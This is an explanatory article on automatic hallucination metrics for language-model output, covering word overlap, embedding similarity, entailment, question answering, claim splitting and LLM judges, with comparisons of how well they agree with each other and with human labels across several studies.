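# Hallucination metrics: how far they agree with one another and with people, and what to require of them

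## What hallucination metrics are and how they score a text

A hallucination metric automatically gives machine-written text a score or label for how well it avoids hallucination. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and automatic summaries, write fluently whether or not the content is right, and people can check only a small share of the output. Researchers and companies therefore use metrics to compare models, to see whether a change to a model helped, and to stop bad answers before they reach users. Common metrics often disagree, in large part because they score text in different ways.

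A hallucination is content in a model's output that is false or that the model's source does not support. Studies differ on which of the two they count. Faithfulness is a text's agreement with the source the model received, such as an article to summarise, and factuality is its agreement with facts about the world. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) make the same distinction in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, but they note that some work treats the source as the "fact", in which case faithfulness and factuality mean the same thing.

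A text can be faithful to its source without being factual, or the reverse. Suppose a model has to summarise a travel brochure that reads, in full, "Sydney, the capital of Australia, has a famous harbour bridge." The sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932" is true, but nothing in the brochure supports it. The brochure does support the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false because the capital is Canberra. A faithfulness metric should flag the first sentence and pass the second, while a factuality metric should do the opposite.

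Ji and colleagues also separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. If an article dates the approval of an Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary says 2021, the error is intrinsic. The bridge's opening date is extrinsic, and it shows that extrinsic content can be correct and even useful. Many faithfulness datasets still count such content as an error. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) defend this practice in *SummaC*, arguing that when summarizers added material, it was mostly wrong. That observation is based on systems from around 2020 and may not hold for newer ones.

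Nearly every metric below compares the text with the source, a reference (a correct answer or summary, usually written by a person), or documents retrieved by a search. Comparison with the source can measure only faithfulness, while comparison with a reference or retrieved documents can measure factuality, to the extent that those texts are correct and complete.

### Comparing the wording

The oldest metrics count the words that two texts share. They were not designed to detect hallucination, but much of the field still uses them by default. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and found that two word-overlap metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, were used most often. The papers gave no reason for choosing the metric in about 77% of the uses recorded.

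Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, introduced the family for scoring summaries. Its member ROUGE-L rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest run of words that appears in both texts in the same order, gaps allowed. For a reference of m words and a candidate of n words:

R = LCS / m

P = LCS / n

F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

Recall (R) is the share of the reference that the candidate reproduces, and precision (P) is the share of the candidate that comes from the reference. The constant β sets the weight of recall. With β = 1, the formula becomes F1 = 2RP / (R + P), which is the version usually used in work on hallucination.

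Take the source "Output rose 45% in the first quarter", seven words long, and use it as the reference for two answers.

| Answer | Words | Shared words in order | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Output fell 45% in the first quarter" (false) | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| "Production was up by nearly half early in the year" (true) | 10 | 2 ("in the") | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

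A common rule labels an answer as hallucinated when its F1 is below 0.3. With ROUGE-L, this rule accepts the false answer, because the single word that reverses the meaning lowers the score by only one seventh. It labels the true answer as hallucinated, because the paraphrase, though faithful, scores near zero.

Lin's own example has the same weakness. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", ROUGE-L gives "police kill the gunman" 0.75 and "the gunman kill police" 0.5. Lin took this as a sign that ROUGE-L works at the sentence level, since the better candidate scores higher. The 0.5 is troubling for hallucination detection, because a sentence that swaps killer and victim still passes the usual cut-off.

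F1 also penalizes correct answers for being long. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate hallucination detection in question answering, gives the example of a model that answers "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" when the reference is just "1813". Recall is perfect, but precision is 1/12, so F1 is 0.15 and the correct answer fails. A correct answer of n words that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1), which is below 0.3 for answers of six or more words. The wrong answer "23 episodes", however, scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

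BERTScore replaces exact matches with similarity of meaning, or something close to it. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, run both texts through a language model such as BERT, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the words around it. They then compute the cosine similarity of every token in one text with every token in the other. Each reference token keeps its best match in the candidate, and the average of these best matches is recall. The same step in the other direction gives precision:

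R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ

P = (1/|y|) Σⱼ maxᵢ xᵢ·yⱼ

Here x is the reference and y is the candidate. Each vector has length one, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. F1 combines the two averages as before. Optional weights give rare words more influence.

Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow part of the scale, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (R − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of a million pairs of randomly matched sentences. Rescaling only makes the scores easier to read and doesn't change the order of systems. Raw and rescaled scores can't be compared with each other, and neither is a percentage of correct content.

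BERTScore helps with paraphrase. Zhang and colleagues note that BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars" against the reference "people like foreign cars". BERTScore should avoid this kind of mistake. But it measures only how close the word vectors are, and the vectors for "rose" and "fell" can be close because the two words appear in similar contexts, despite being opposites. Every other word in the false answer has an exact match in the source, and the formula does not single out the one mismatch that makes the answer false.

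### Testing whether the source supports the text

An entailment classifier takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). When the classifier is used as a hallucination metric, the source is the premise, the model's text is the hypothesis, and the probability of entailment is the score. A neutral result counts against the text as much as a contradiction if the metric measures faithfulness, but it should not count against the text if the metric measures factuality, because a statement that the source doesn't address may well be true.

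The classifier has to check whether "Output fell 45% in the first quarter" can be true if the source is right. Output can't have both risen and fallen over the same quarter, so the correct label is contradiction, however many words the sentences share. For the true answer, the classifier has to match "production" with "output", "nearly half" with 45%, and "early in the year" with the first quarter. The correct label is entailment, though a particular classifier may well miss one of those links.

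Developers train most entailment classifiers on pairs of single sentences, which limits their use on long sources. Laban and colleagues give an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence has no support. The classifier gave entailment a probability of 0.91 when it received the whole document and summary at once. They instead score every document sentence against every summary sentence, keep the best score for each summary sentence, and average those scores. In the example, the best scores are 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04, which average to 0.67. The summary would score 0.985 without the unsupported sentence.

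Averaging can hide an invented sentence, in this metric and in several others. If nine sentences of a summary scored 1 and a tenth, wholly invented, scored 0, the summary would get 0.9. A second version of the SummaC metric replaces the maximum with a small trained layer that uses the whole distribution of scores for a sentence, so one stray high value matters less, but it still averages over the sentences at the end.

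Question-answering metrics break the comparison into smaller parts. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, built theirs for chatbots that draw on a given passage. It works as follows:

1. Mark the named entities and noun phrases in the response.
2. For each, generate a question to which that phrase is the answer.
3. Answer the question again, from the response alone, and drop the question if the phrase does not come back. Drop questions about "I" or "you" too, since they concern opinion or small talk.
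4. Answer the remaining questions from the source passage, allowing "no answer".
5. Compare each pair of answers. An identical pair scores 1. Otherwise an entailment classifier compares them, so that "LA" can match "Los Angeles"; entailment scores 1, contradiction or a missing answer scores 0, and a neutral verdict falls back on word overlap.
6. Average over the questions.

Q² directly checks only the noun phrases it selects in its first step. In "Output fell 45% in the first quarter", these are "output", "45%" and "the first quarter", so no question has "fell" as its answer. If "fell" is wrong, Q² can detect the error only if a question containing it, such as "What fell 45% in the first quarter?", leads the answering model to find no answer in the source. If the model answers "output" instead, the two answers match and the false statement gets full credit.

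Trained checkers are smaller models that developers train specifically to decide whether a source supports a statement. They descend from entailment classifiers and differ from them mostly in their training data. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (Wang, Kulkarni and Qi, 2024) describes and improves on AlignScore, a widely used checker. AlignScore's developers trained it on 4.7 million examples from seven language tasks, including question answering, paraphrase and fact verification. AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the text into sentences. It then scores each sentence against each chunk, keeps each sentence's highest score and averages those scores.

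*MiniCheck* (2024) instead uses a small, deliberately hard training set. For each fact in a claim, the developers had GPT-4 write two sentences that support the fact only when read together, and then a document containing all the sentences. They then left out one sentence of a pair and regenerated the document, which produced a nearly identical text that no longer supports the claim. A model trained on these documents has to check every fact in a sentence and combine evidence from different places. The best version has 770 million parameters and was trained on 35,000 examples, 14,000 of them synthetic. It scores each sentence against each document, and a sentence counts as supported if at least one document supports it. Like most trained checkers, it does not explain its scores.

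### Splitting a text into claims, or asking another model

A sentence can contain both true and false claims, so some metrics first split the text into single claims. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, does this for biographies. A language model breaks the text into atomic facts (short statements that each contain one piece of information), a search retrieves passages for each fact, and a model decides whether they support it. The score is the share of supported facts. *MiniCheck* reports that a FActScore biography of 110 to 150 words contains 26 to 41 atomic facts, and that comparing each one with five documents takes 130 to 205 separate checks.

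The factual correctness metric in RAGAS, a toolkit for systems that answer from retrieved documents, splits both the answer and a reference answer into claims. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can We Trust the Judges?* that a language model, GPT-4o by default, then compares the two sets of claims, and that the metric reports precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, and recall is the share of the reference's claims that the answer covers. A user who wants a hallucination rate should look at precision, because F1 also falls when an answer leaves claims out. For example, an answer that states only two of a reference's four claims, both correctly, contains nothing false and has a precision of 1, but its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is 0.67.

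The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the checking. FActScore reports the share of claims that are supported, so one invented claim among ten lowers the score by a tenth. *MiniCheck* tested splitting sentences into facts and counted a sentence as supported only if every fact in it was, so one invented fact makes the whole sentence count as unsupported.

With a language-model judge, the evaluator only has to write a prompt that contains the text, the source or reference, and instructions, and a general language model returns a label. For the two answers about output, the judge would have to compare the direction, size and period in each answer with those in the source. It should find that the false answer contradicts the source on direction and that the true answer agrees with the source but is less precise.

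The prompt then defines hallucination, and two prompts can define it differently. Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, gave their judge five options. The answer may be a consistent subset of the reference material (A), a consistent superset of it (B), the same in all details (C), in disagreement with it (D), or different in ways that do not matter for factuality (E). They counted B and D as hallucinated, so an answer that adds a true detail can fail. *The Illusion of Progress* offered "correct", "incorrect" and "refuse". One example answer in its prompt names the right actor, adds the film series, and is marked correct.

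The two also treat refusals differently. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't have enough information" as a hallucination, whereas Kulkarni and colleagues found that their judge gave better scores to models that tended to decline. Both used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, although Kulkarni and colleagues label it "GPT-4" in their results. Readers who are told only "we used GPT-4 as a judge" therefore can't be sure which model was used or how it scored refusals.

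### From a score to a verdict

Judges usually return a label, but most of the other metrics return a number. Converting that number into "hallucinated" or "sound" requires a cut-off, and choosing one means trading missed hallucinations against false alarms. The hit rate is the share of hallucinated items that the metric flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound items that it wrongly flags. Where a high score means support, raising the cut-off flags more items and so raises both rates.

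Practice varies a good deal:

- *The Illusion of Progress* uses 0.3 for ROUGE-L because earlier work did.
- Honovich and colleagues use 0.5 for Q² and say that the number is arbitrary.
- *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), a study of methods for marking answers to open questions, sets a threshold on BERTScore in the same manner.
- *MiniCheck* takes the midpoint of the scale, 0.5, for all datasets, where much earlier work had tuned a separate cut-off for each.
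- Kulkarni and colleagues pick the cut-off that gives the best weighted F1, an accuracy measure averaged over the two labels, on data that people have already labelled.

Tuning the cut-off on labelled data overstates how well a metric will work in use, because a user with new data has no labels to tune on. Tuning can also produce a useless rule. In one dataset of Kulkarni and colleagues, where most responses were hallucinated, the best cut-off for one trained metric labelled 2,949 of 2,950 responses as hallucinated. A fixed cut-off avoids tuning, and *MiniCheck* reports that its exact position matters little for most checkers because their scores cluster at the two ends. Scores near the ends can still be wrong. Wang and colleagues found that AlignScore gave a correct sentence 0.98 when it contained "2,000 ft" and 0.02 when it contained "2000 ft".

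If a metric ranks a false answer above a true one, changing the threshold cannot correct the order. In the output example, the false answer scores 0.86 and the true one 0.24, so any threshold that flags the false answer also flags the true one.

### Single answers and whole systems

A metric can be used at the item level, to judge single answers, or at the system level, to estimate how often a model hallucinates or to rank several models. The system-level score is usually an average of item-level scores. Q², for example, averages the scores for individual questions to score a response, then averages the response scores to score a system.

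A metric that performs well on whole models may perform poorly on single answers, and vice versa. If 20 of 100 answers contain hallucinations and a metric flags 20 answers, 10 of them correctly, its estimate of the model's hallucination rate is exactly right at 20%, because the 10 misses and 10 false alarms cancel out. But it is a poor filter for single answers, because it misses half of the hallucinated answers and half of its flags are wrong. A metric that overstates every model's rate by the same amount still ranks the models correctly.

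So it matters whether a metric was tested on whole systems or on single texts, and for what quality. Lin correlated the average ROUGE scores of summarization systems with average human ratings of content coverage, meaning how much of a human-written summary the automatic one included. That is evidence about systems and coverage, so it offers little support for using ROUGE-L to decide whether a particular answer is false. Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore at both levels, but on translations and image captions. Later work on hallucination has moved towards single items. TRUE, a 2022 collection of 11 labelled datasets, tests metrics on single items on principle and, Gharsallah and colleagues report, treats system-level correlation as the wrong target.

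### Metrics and detectors

Much of the literature concerns hallucination detectors, which are easy to confuse with metrics. A detector in this sense is meant to predict that an answer is wrong, often from signs of the model's uncertainty. It doesn't need a reference, so it can be used when nobody has the right answer. Semantic entropy, for instance, is computed by drawing several answers to the same question and measuring how far they differ in meaning.

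Testing a detector requires reference answers and a metric that compares the model's answers with them. In *The Illusion of Progress*, a model answers questions for which the researchers have reference answers. A metric compares each answer with its reference and labels it as hallucinated or not, and the researchers then measure how well the detector's scores separate the two labels. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) similarly labels an answer as hallucinated when its ROUGE-L score is at or below a threshold, then reports how many of those answers its detector catches at a false alarm rate of 10%.

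A detector's published score therefore depends on the metric used to label the answers, which may be named only in the methods section. If the labels come from ROUGE-L, a detector that merely flags long answers will score higher for doing so, because ROUGE-L marks long correct answers as hallucinated. On the two answers about output, a detector would get a perfect score by passing the one that said "fell" and flagging the paraphrase.

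## Evidence that common metrics disagree with one another and with people

The two answers about output are invented, and a metric that fails on them might still do well on ordinary text. To test this, researchers run several metrics on the same texts and compare the results with one another and, where they can, with human labels. Kulkarni and colleagues published one of the broadest comparisons in November 2025. They found that most metrics correlated weakly with one another, and that only a language-model judge agreed with the labels fairly consistently.

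### Six kinds of metric on the same texts

Kulkarni and colleagues tested six kinds of metric:

- Word overlap: ROUGE-L, SacreBLEU (a standardized BLEU) and Knowledge-F1, which counts the words that an answer shares with its source.
- Similarity of word vectors: BERTScore and K-BertScore. K-BertScore compares the answer with the source instead of a reference answer.
- UniEval, a trained evaluator that gives separate scores for consistency and groundedness.
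- Q², the question-answering metric.
- Classifiers that return a label: Critic, an entailment classifier whose developers trained it on dialogue, and the GPT-4o-mini judge.
- An ensemble, which merges UniEval consistency, K-BertScore, Q², Critic and the judge into one score.

They applied these metrics to four datasets. In FaithDial and Begin, a system must continue a conversation using a given passage. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people may answer wrongly because of common misconceptions, and HaluEval includes both question answering and dialogue. For FaithDial and TruthfulQA, the researchers generated new answers with 37 models from five families (OPT, Llama, OLMo, Phi and Gemma), ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. They also used five decoding methods, which are rules for picking each next word. Greedy decoding and beam search favour the most probable text, while the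 three sampling methods choose more randomly.

Nobody labelled those new answers, so they can show only whether the metrics agree with one another. The comparison with people uses Begin and HaluEval, which came with both texts and labels. Begin's replies came from four systems from the era of GPT-2 and T5. Annotators had marked them as faithful, unfaithful or generic, and Kulkarni and colleagues left out the generic ones. ChatGPT generated HaluEval's hallucinated answers, so those labels mostly record an answer's source rather than a reader's judgement of it.

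The table below shows how well six of the metrics matched the labels. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the two labels, weighting each by how common the label is. Kulkarni and colleagues put the weighted F1 of random guessing at 0.50 to 0.56. CMU, TC and WoW are the three collections of conversations in Begin.

| Metric | Begin CMU | Begin TC | Begin WoW | HaluEval dialogue | HaluEval QA | Average |
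|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Ensemble | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Critic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| K-BertScore | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Q² | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.54 |

The judge has the highest average and the narrowest range, but it comes first on only two of the five parts. The other metrics' scores vary much more. Critic falls from 0.83 on Begin WoW to 0.49 on HaluEval dialogue, which is worse than guessing, even though both consist of conversations based on given knowledge. Critic comes from the makers of FaithDial, a dataset of corrected replies from Wizard of Wikipedia, and Begin WoW draws on the same collection, so Critic probably scored well there because the material was familiar.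 Testing it only on Begin WoW would not have revealed the drop.

Q² shows the opposite pattern, scoring 0.87 on HaluEval's questions and 0.40 on Begin CMU. Its low average may be due more to the cut-off than to the metric. Flagging every reply in Begin CMU would score 0.75, as the identical results of three other metrics show, so the cut-off behind Q²'s 0.40 wasn't the best available. Q² also beat the ensemble, K-BertScore and UniEval consistency on both Begin CMU and Begin TC when measured by the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no cut-off.

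The paper's main results table, the one readers are most likely to quote, also uses that second measure. It gives weighted F1 for Critic and the judge but the area under the precision-recall curve for the rest, so its columns are not comparable. Comparing the numbers directly would put Q² third with 0.68, just ahead of Critic, but Q² is fifth on the common scale above.

Metrics with similar scores can also flag very different numbers of replies. On Begin TC, Critic scored 0.74 and the judge 0.71, yet Critic flagged 3,704 of the 3,805 replies (97%) and the judge flagged 1,993 (52%). Annotators had labelled about 82% of the replies unfaithful (inferred from the accuracy of the metrics that flagged every reply), so Critic overestimated the hallucination rate by about 15 percentage points and the judge underestimated it by about 30. On HaluEval's 10,000 answers to questions, half of which were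 hallucinated by design, UniEval consistency flagged 6%, the judge 37% and K-BertScore 51%.

### How the metrics compare with each other

Kulkarni and colleagues also measured how well the metrics agree with one another, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two metrics put the texts in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed. They describe most of the correlations as weak or absent. K-BertScore and Q² had a mild positive correlation on every dataset. They found significant agreement among the metrics only on Begin WoW.

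UniEval consistency and the judge had a moderate negative correlation on Begin. If a higher score means a more consistent reply on both metrics, the judge tended to mark as hallucinated the replies that UniEval rated more consistent. Two metrics can also be right equally often but about different replies. Critic and the judge had similar weighted F1 on Begin CMU and on Begin WoW, but the correlation between them differed a good deal across the two.

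The metrics also disagreed on whether the larger of the 37 models hallucinate less. On TruthfulQA, K-BertScore results worsened with model size, while Critic and the judge showed improvement. Critic also showed conflicting trends on TruthfulQA and FaithDial. Part of the conflict comes from models that decline to answer, as the Gemma models often did. A refusal gets a low K-BertScore because it shares little with the source text, but it contains nothing false for Critic or the judge to flag.

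Kulkarni and colleagues then tested whether scores differed between model size groups. K-BertScore and BERTScore showed no significant difference on TruthfulQA, and neither did Critic or UniEval consistency on FaithDial. They write that only the judge showed a significant effect on both datasets, but their table of p-values also lists ROUGE-L, SacreBLEU, UniEval groundedness and Q² below 0.05 on both. A significant difference between size groups is not necessarily an improvement.

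The metrics agreed more about instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Nearly all of them showed a significant effect, except SacreBLEU and K-BertScore on FaithDial. Most also gave better scores to greedy decoding and beam search than to sampling, except the two BERTScore variants on FaithDial. So metrics that disagree about single answers can still agree about a change that affects many answers.

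The study covers only dialogue and question answering. It leaves out summarization, the task for which researchers developed ROUGE and many of the faithfulness metrics. The newest of its 37 models, such as Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, date from 2024, and the replies in Begin are older.

### Earlier comparisons

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) is a large comparison of metrics for summarization, based on human labels for 2,250 summaries of news articles. Three crowd workers checked each sentence against the article and named the type of any error they found. Errors appeared in 43% of the summaries from the CNN/DM dataset and 92% of those from XSum, whose summaries are a single sentence long.

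That gap can make a poor metric look good, because a metric that merely gives lower scores to XSum summaries will correlate with the human labels even if it can't distinguish accurate XSum summaries from inaccurate ones. Pagnoni and colleagues therefore used partial correlations, which control for differences between datasets and between summarization systems.

The highest remaining Pearson correlation with the human labels was only 0.27, for the precision version of BERTScore. FactCC, an entailment classifier trained on artificial errors, reached 0.20 and ROUGE-L 0.13, while the question-answering metrics QAGS and FEQA had 0.06 and 0.00. FactCC had the highest rank correlation, at 0.30. The paper's text gives BERTScore a rank correlation of 0.35, but its results table gives 0.24. FactCC's Pearson correlation also differed greatly between datasets, at 0.36 on CNN/DM and 0.07 on XSum.

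The metrics differed partly because they detect different types of error. FactCC was best at detecting errors within a single statement, such as the wrong person or the wrong verb, but was nearly useless for errors in how sentences connect. DAE, an entailment metric that works on grammatical relations, did best on those. ROUGE-L mostly picked up material that was not in the article. On CNN/DM, FactCC, DAE and QAGS also did worse on summaries from pretrained models, the newer kind at the time, than on those from older systems. Pagnoni and colleagues suggest that the artificial errors used to train entailment metrics were more like the older systems' mistakes.

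*TRUE* (2022) reached a more favourable result. It compared 12 metrics on 11 labelled datasets covering summarization, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrase. It scored each metric by AUROC, the probability that the metric rates a randomly chosen sound text as sounder than a randomly chosen hallucinated one. Guessing gives 0.5.

Three metrics scored well above the rest on average over nine of the datasets: a large entailment classifier (0.815), SummaC (0.814) and a version of Q² built on larger models (0.807). The next best metric scored 0.722, and simple word overlap scored 0.638. The best metric varied by dataset, with the entailment metrics first on six, Q² on four, and BERTScore on the early version of Begin, where it scored 0.879. On a dataset of labelled XSum summaries, BERTScore scored 0.495, no better than chance.

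*TRUE* and Pagnoni and colleagues reached very different conclusions, even though *TRUE* includes 671 of the FRANK summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues studied. BERTScore has an AUROC of 0.843 on those summaries, against a partial correlation of 0.27 in the original study. The most likely reason for the gap is that *TRUE* pooled the CNN/DM and XSum summaries without a correction, so a metric could score higher by telling the two datasets apart. On two other datasets in *TRUE*, which keep the two sources separate, BERTScore's AUROC drops to 0.691 for CNN/DM and 0.495 for XSum. This suggests that the original study's lower figure is the better guide to how BERTScore would do on a single kind of text.

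The results for Begin conflict too. BERTScore was the best metric on Begin in *TRUE*, but when Kulkarni and colleagues tested K-BertScore on Begin WoW, it did no better than a rule that flags every reply. The early version of Begin in *TRUE* has 836 examples from two systems and counts generic replies as inconsistent, while Kulkarni and colleagues used replies from four systems and dropped the generic ones. The two scores may also use different language models. A claim that BERTScore works on Begin is hard to check without these details.

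Both of these comparisons used English. *Comparing Hallucination Detection Methods for Multilingual Generation* (Kang, Blevins and Zettlemoyer, 2024) tested metrics in other languages too. It asked BLOOMZ-mt, a multilingual model, for biographies of 500 people in 19 languages and compared the output with Wikipedia. In the six languages with the most training data, it found that word-overlap metrics generally did not correlate with entailment metrics.

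Kang and colleagues also checked a sample by hand in English and Chinese. The entailment score had a correlation of 0.49 with the share of facts in a sentence that Wikipedia supported, compared with 0.21 for the precision version of ROUGE-1, which counts single words. When each sentence contained just one fact, the correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.19. This is a problem for pipelines that check claims one at a time, because they rely on checking short statements.

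Kang and colleagues also tried a version that compares each biography with other samples from the same model instead of a reference. Its entailment scores correlated at 0.55 with the Wikipedia-based scores in English but at only 0.05 in Korean. This is only partly due to the metrics, because the model produced little text to score, averaging two tokens per biography in Korean and less than one in Hungarian.

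### Detectors in recent studies

More recent comparisons, most of them from 2026, show the same pattern for detectors, which need no reference. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, studied three scores that use a model's internal state. Two of them start from the vectors that the model computes for the m tokens of a text. Take the matrix of dot products between those vectors, and let λ₁ to λₘ be its eigenvalues, which describe how widely the vectors spread in different directions. Then:

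Hidden score = (1/m) Σᵢ log λᵢ

Matrix entropy = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ, with qᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ

The third, the attention score, averages how strongly each token attends to itself. For all three, a higher value is supposed to indicate hallucination.

Yeats and colleagues wrote template answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, and introduced controlled defects into them. They fed the answers to Llama 3.1-8B and recorded each score. The table gives the AUROC for the most severe version of each of four defects, with the three subjects mixed. Each figure comes from the model's best-performing layer, so it somewhat overstates performance.

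| Defect | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Answer repeated with conflicting numbers | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut off early | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

An AUROC of 0.03, much worse than guessing, means that the hidden score rated nearly every self-contradicting answer as sounder than the correct ones. Matrix entropy, computed from the same eigenvalues, detected them all. Answer length is a plausible reason for the difference. The hidden score and the attention score are divided by the number of tokens, but matrix entropy is not. The repeated answers are longer than the correct ones, and the cut-off answers are shorter. If length is the reason, matrix entropy is partly a measure of length.

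Wrong numbers, the defect closest to an ordinary hallucination, were the hardest to detect. The hidden score reached 0.92 on multiplication alone but only 0.57 on the mixture, because it varies more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. Yeats and colleagues largely fixed this by comparing each answer with copies containing slightly different numbers, which raised the hidden score's AUROC on the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96. The method needs answers that are easy to alter this way, and the test used synthetic text and one model.

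Published detector scores are hard to compare because benchmarks define and measure hallucination differently (Belikova and Rykov, 2026, *Mycelium*). Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tried to remove that obstacle by running 16 detectors under one procedure on 17 datasets, with four main models from the Llama and Qwen families. The detectors' rankings still changed from task to task. For Qwen3-8B, self-evaluation, which asks the model whether its own answer is true, had an AUROC of 0.77 on question answering, compared with 0.67 for perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words. On answers based on retrieved documents, self-evaluation fell to 0.57 and perplexity rose to 0.69.

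*OpenHalDet* also tests detectors on summaries, where they do poorly. None exceeded 0.70 for any of the four models. One detector, a classifier trained on internal states, reached 0.93 on tool-use tasks with Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.67 on summaries from the same model. GPT-4o-mini supplied the labels, so these figures measure agreement with that model, not with people. The judge of Kulkarni and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, and its weighted F1 was as low as 0.66 on one part of the data, so some of the detectors' apparent errors may be errors in the labels.

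Average scores don't show whether two detectors miss the same hallucinated answers. Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, compared three families of detector: those that check whether repeated samples agree, those that use word probabilities, and language-model judges. Chauhan took the best detector from each family for three models on four datasets. The share of hallucinated answers on which two of these detectors gave opposite verdicts ranged from 4% to 57%.

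Chauhan's explanation is that each family uses a different signal. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, a consistency check misses the error. If the model also gives that answer with high probability, a probability-based detector misses it too, and only a judge that doesn't make the same error can catch it. If the model gives a different wrong answer each time, each with high probability, the consistency check should catch the errors, but the probability-based detector should miss them.

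Two metrics can agree with each other and still detect hallucinations poorly. The 4% disagreement was between the consistency check and the judge on GPT-4o's answers to unanswerable questions, where their AUROCs were 0.50 and 0.53, little better than chance. Hallucinations were also harder to detect in the larger models' answers. On trivia questions, the best detector in each family scored between 0.79 and 0.84 for Llama-3-8B but between 0.65 and 0.68 for GPT-4o.

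*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026), a smaller comparison with similar results, ran six detectors on 600 answers from models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Three of the detectors gave correct answers higher hallucination scores than false ones. The labels were automatic and the models very small, so this is weak evidence about larger systems.

### Newer judges and human labels

Language-model judges were the most reliable metric in Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison, and they have since improved. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, alongside ROUGE-L, BERTScore and an entailment classifier. The test set was 900 answers by three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, to questions from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. One person labelled all the answers for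 factual correctness, and a second labelled 300 of them.

Cohen's kappa between the two people was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Valjakka and colleagues report that the automatic methods agreed substantially less with the human annotator overall, and also disagreed substantially with one another.

The paper attributes much of the problem to the standard that a metric applies. A strict faithfulness standard fails a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the short reference, while a factual-correctness standard passes it. People had labelled this test set for correctness, so every such failure counts as a false alarm.

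Valjakka and colleagues tested this by giving the judges different prompts. For most combinations of judge and answering model, the judge agreed better with the human labels when asked about factual correctness rather than faithfulness, and a smaller share of its errors were false alarms. The size of the effect varied between the frontier judges, so using a stronger model does not by itself remove the problem. A user can fix part of the disagreement by improving the judge's prompt, which is not possible with ROUGE-L.

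*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), which trained detectors on labels from GPT-5 mini, found that this recent judge closely matched the human labels supplied with TruthfulQA. The judge agreed with the human labels on 95.3% of 1,853 answers, which works out to a kappa of about 0.91. It missed only 0.46% of the incorrect answers but marked 8.5% of the correct ones as incorrect, typically because they were hedged or incomplete.

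Valjakka and colleagues used the same judge and some of the same questions, so the contrast may come partly from the answers. Those supplied with TruthfulQA have settled labels, but a model's answer can surround a correct core with extra detail, and the two standards differ on such answers. The 95.3% also leaves out 147 of the original 2,000 answers, which the judge first called hallucinated and then, on a second look, factual. Counting all of those as errors would lower agreement to 88%. The result of Valjakka and colleagues is more relevant to scoring a model's free-form output.

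Longer and more complicated output seems to be even harder to evaluate. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared a judge with human annotators on records of AI agents working through industrial tasks. The judge caught 92.2% of the hallucinated records, but about a fifth of its flags were false alarms, and kappa was only 0.46. In 32 further cases, the judge and the annotators both found a hallucination but disagreed about its type or location.

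When a metric disagrees with a human label, the label is sometimes wrong. *TRUE* examined 80 items on which its three best metrics all disagreed with the human label, and found the label wrong in 35 of them, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100 items. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) likewise reports that when language models and human annotators disagreed about a hallucination, adjudicators sided with the models in most cases, especially where the models had given detailed reasons and pointed to the passage in question. The adjudicators may therefore have been swayed partly by how well the models argued.

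## How the choice of metric changes rankings and research findings

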